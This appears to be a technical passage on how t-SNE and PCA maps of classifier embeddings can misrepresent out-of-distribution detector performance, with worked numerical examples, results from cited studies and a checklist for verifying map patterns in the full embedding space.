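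A theorem explains the jump. Suppose two clusters lie far apart on the map, with centres θ and −θ, and x is almost equally similar to both, with a slight preference ε for the first. Split the added point's position into a part y∥ along the line between the centres and a part y⊥ across it. Near the midpoint, the force on the point is proportional to

y∥ − y⊥ + cεθ

where c is a positive constant. The second term pulls the point onto the line, but the first pushes it along the line, away from the midpoint. The midpoint is therefore unstable, and even a tiny ε decides which cluster the point joins. An outlier halfway between deer and trucks can end up in the deer cluster, with nothing on the map to show how nearly it joined the trucks.

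Liu and colleagues turn this instability into a perturbation score. They shift a point's embedding x_i by a distance λ, find its new position with all other points frozen, and measure how far it has moved from its old position y_i:

perturbation score = max over e of ‖f_i(x_i + λe) − y_i‖

Here f_i is the map for point i, and e runs over the top three principal directions of the data and their opposites, so the score is the largest of six movements. λ was set to 2. A high score means a moderate change in the embedding would move the point to a distant part of the map.

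In the deer, truck and automobile clusters, the score had an average AUROC of 0.747 for identifying the misplaced textures. Kernel PCA, which applies PCA after a nonlinear transformation, reached 0.698. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the data, reached 0.410, worse than chance.

This shows that the score can find some of the points that t-SNE misplaces, but it is weak evidence that the score is a good detector. Liu and colleagues fitted both alternatives to the same mixed data to treat the methods alike. A third of that data was textures, so the alternatives learned textures as part of what was normal, whereas an ordinary detector would be fitted only to ID data. The average also covers only three selected clusters, and the study does not compare the score with nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis distance fitted to CIFAR-10's training images.

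The method assumes that one point hardly affects the others. When Liu and colleagues added a point to 5,000 CIFAR-10 embeddings at a perplexity of 25, the rest of the map changed by about 4% of its overall size. They started the second run from the first map, so they tested whether that solution was stable, not whether a fresh run would find it again. The assumption fails for data like Bergam and colleagues' two Gaussians, where adding one central point made the clusters disappear.

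### Why a map and a detector disagree

The algorithm that produces a plot usually receives the outliers along with the ID data, while a detector is fitted only to ID data. Suppose embeddings have 500 uncorrelated features with a variance of 1, and outliers differ only by a shift of 3 along one feature. If PCA receives 1,000 points of each kind, that feature has the largest variance, 3.25, so the first component roughly follows it and the plot shows two distinct clouds. A detector that used this feature alone would have an AUROC of 0.98. But Mahalanobis distance fitted to the ID data weights all 500 features equally. The shift adds 9 to a squared distance that has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 32, so the AUROC is only 0.58.

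Colours also give the viewer labels that the detector lacks. If red outliers fill one side of a cluster and blue ID points fill the other, a viewer can draw a boundary between them even without a gap. If all the points were grey, they would look like a single class.

The detector applies one threshold to distances in the full embedding space, whereas t-SNE adjusts to local density. Suppose cats are typically a distance of 1 from their nearest training embeddings, trucks are 5 from theirs, and the threshold is 6. A large group of outliers that are 1 from one another and 4 from the nearest cat may appear as a separate cluster in the plot, but the detector misses them all. t-SNE may also draw a lone outlier inside the truck cluster even though the detector flags it for being 10 from the nearest truck.

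Finally, FPR95 can depend on very few points. For example, in a map of 2,000 ID images and 1,000 outliers, the outliers might all score between 2 and 3, and every ID image either below 1 or above 3. If 80 ID images score above 3, the detector can accept 95% of ID images with a threshold of 1, and FPR95 is 0%. If 120 score above 3, the threshold must rise above 3, and FPR95 is 100%. The AUROC falls only from 0.96 to 0.94. The 40 additional images are just over 1% of the points on the map, and other points may cover them.

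A plot of an embedding cannot show how well a detector works, because detectors that use the same embedding can perform differently. In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify bone and soft-tissue tumours from chemical marks on their DNA, and used brain tumours as outliers. With embeddings of 500 numbers, nearest-neighbour distance had an FPR95 of 7.8% and Mahalanobis distance had one of 47.3%. These rates match 10 and 61 of the 129 bone and soft-tissue tumours in the test set, which suggests that the paper used the reversed form of FPR95.

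### Separable with labels, missed without them

A viewer looking at coloured points has an advantage similar to that of a linear probe trained on outlier examples. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, measured how large this advantage can be. A linear classifier learned from labelled ID and outlier embeddings and then scored held-out ones. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance used only the ID training data. The table gives the AUROC of the classifier and of the better of the two distance rules:

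| Network and ID data | Outliers | With labelled outliers | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.953 | 0.635 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.977 | 0.919 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | 1.000 | 0.753 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.942 | 0.926 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Textures | 1.000 | 0.993 |

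The classifiers in the first two rows did almost equally well, but the distance rules differed by 0.28. So how well a classifier separates outliers using labels is a poor guide to how well a distance rule detects them without labels. The table may understate the gap between the two, because picking the better distance rule requires knowing which points are outliers.

The classifier can also succeed for reasons unrelated to class. STL-10 is another collection of small photographs, and it shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. The classifier still separated the two collections with an AUROC of 1.000 in the CIFAR-10 networks, so it must have relied largely on differences in how the images were made. A coloured map could show a gap for the same reason.

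Balachandran's explanation is that a detector fitted only to ID data can't give extra weight to the direction that separates the outliers, as in the example with 500 features.

An error in a benchmark of scanned documents led to the study. Memos were the designated outliers, but they were also in the network's training data and the detector's reference data. One detector's AUROC rose from 0.326 to 0.911 after Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network.

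Balachandran reproduced this error in a controlled test, using automobiles as the outliers for a ResNet-50 trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The better distance rule had an AUROC of 0.251 when the reference data included automobiles and 0.990 when it excluded them. The network and the test embeddings were the same in both cases, so a map of the test images would have been identical.

Balachandran also retracts an earlier result. A previous version of the paper reported that the gap between the two kinds of score grows as outliers get closer to the training data, with a correlation of −0.79 between gap and distance. But that version used a detector's AUROC as the measure of distance, and the gap is calculated by subtracting a detector's AUROC. If the classifier always scores 0.95 and the detectors score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, the gaps are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.35, which have a perfect negative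 correlation with the detectors' scores whatever the outliers are. With an independent measure of distance, from a separate encoder, the correlation over the same nine pairs of datasets was −0.035.

It is similarly circular to try several perplexities, keep the map that best matches the AUROC, and then use that map to confirm the AUROC.

### A checking procedure

Several checks can show whether a pattern on a map reflects how the detector behaves:

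1. Compute the scores in the full space. Fit the detector to ID training embeddings only, make sure that no outlier class is among them, and score new ID images and outliers. Report AUROC and FPR95, and specify which form of FPR95 is used.
2. Draw histograms of the scores for ID images and for each outlier set, with the same threshold marked on all of them. Box plots for each class, like those of Alom and colleagues, show which ID classes the detector flags too often.
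3. Draw the map twice, coloured once by dataset and once by score. An island of outliers with low scores is a group that the detector misses. High scores inside a class cluster mark outliers that the detector catches but the map conceals.
4. Repeat the map with several random seeds and perplexities, chosen in advance. Also vary the number of outliers, since a group may form an island only when it is large enough.
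5. Compare the map with a PCA plot whose axes come from the ID training data alone. A gap in that plot also exists in the full space, but overlap is inconclusive.

The single threshold in step 2 matters because a user does not know in advance which outliers will appear. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN, a detector based on the top-class probability, on a CIFAR-10 network. At the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, ODIN missed 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet images and 50.9% of house numbers. With a threshold chosen for house numbers, it missed 18.5% of them but also flagged 18.5% of ID images.

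Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also use simulated scores to show that detectors with the same AUROC can have very different histograms. In one pair, both detectors are perfect, but one leaves a wide gap between ID and outlier scores and the other almost none, so a small error in the threshold would harm only the second. But the width of the gap depends on the scale of the score. For example, squaring every distance would change the histogram but not the ranking.

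Changing t-SNE's perplexity can expose false structure. In mouse stem cell data, Liu and colleagues found many spurious small clusters at low perplexity, and these largely disappeared at a perplexity of 25. They recommend raising the perplexity until further increases do little to stabilise the positions of the least stable points. This does not remove every artefact. At a perplexity of 150, t-SNE still split a continuous spiral sheet of points into two pieces. A pattern that appears at every perplexity tried may also be misleading, since every t-SNE map discards much of the distance information.

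Any hypothesis from the map needs to be tested in the full embedding space. If textures seem to fall among trucks on the map, one can take textures that were not plotted, find those that the detector accepts, and count how many have a truck as their nearest training embedding.
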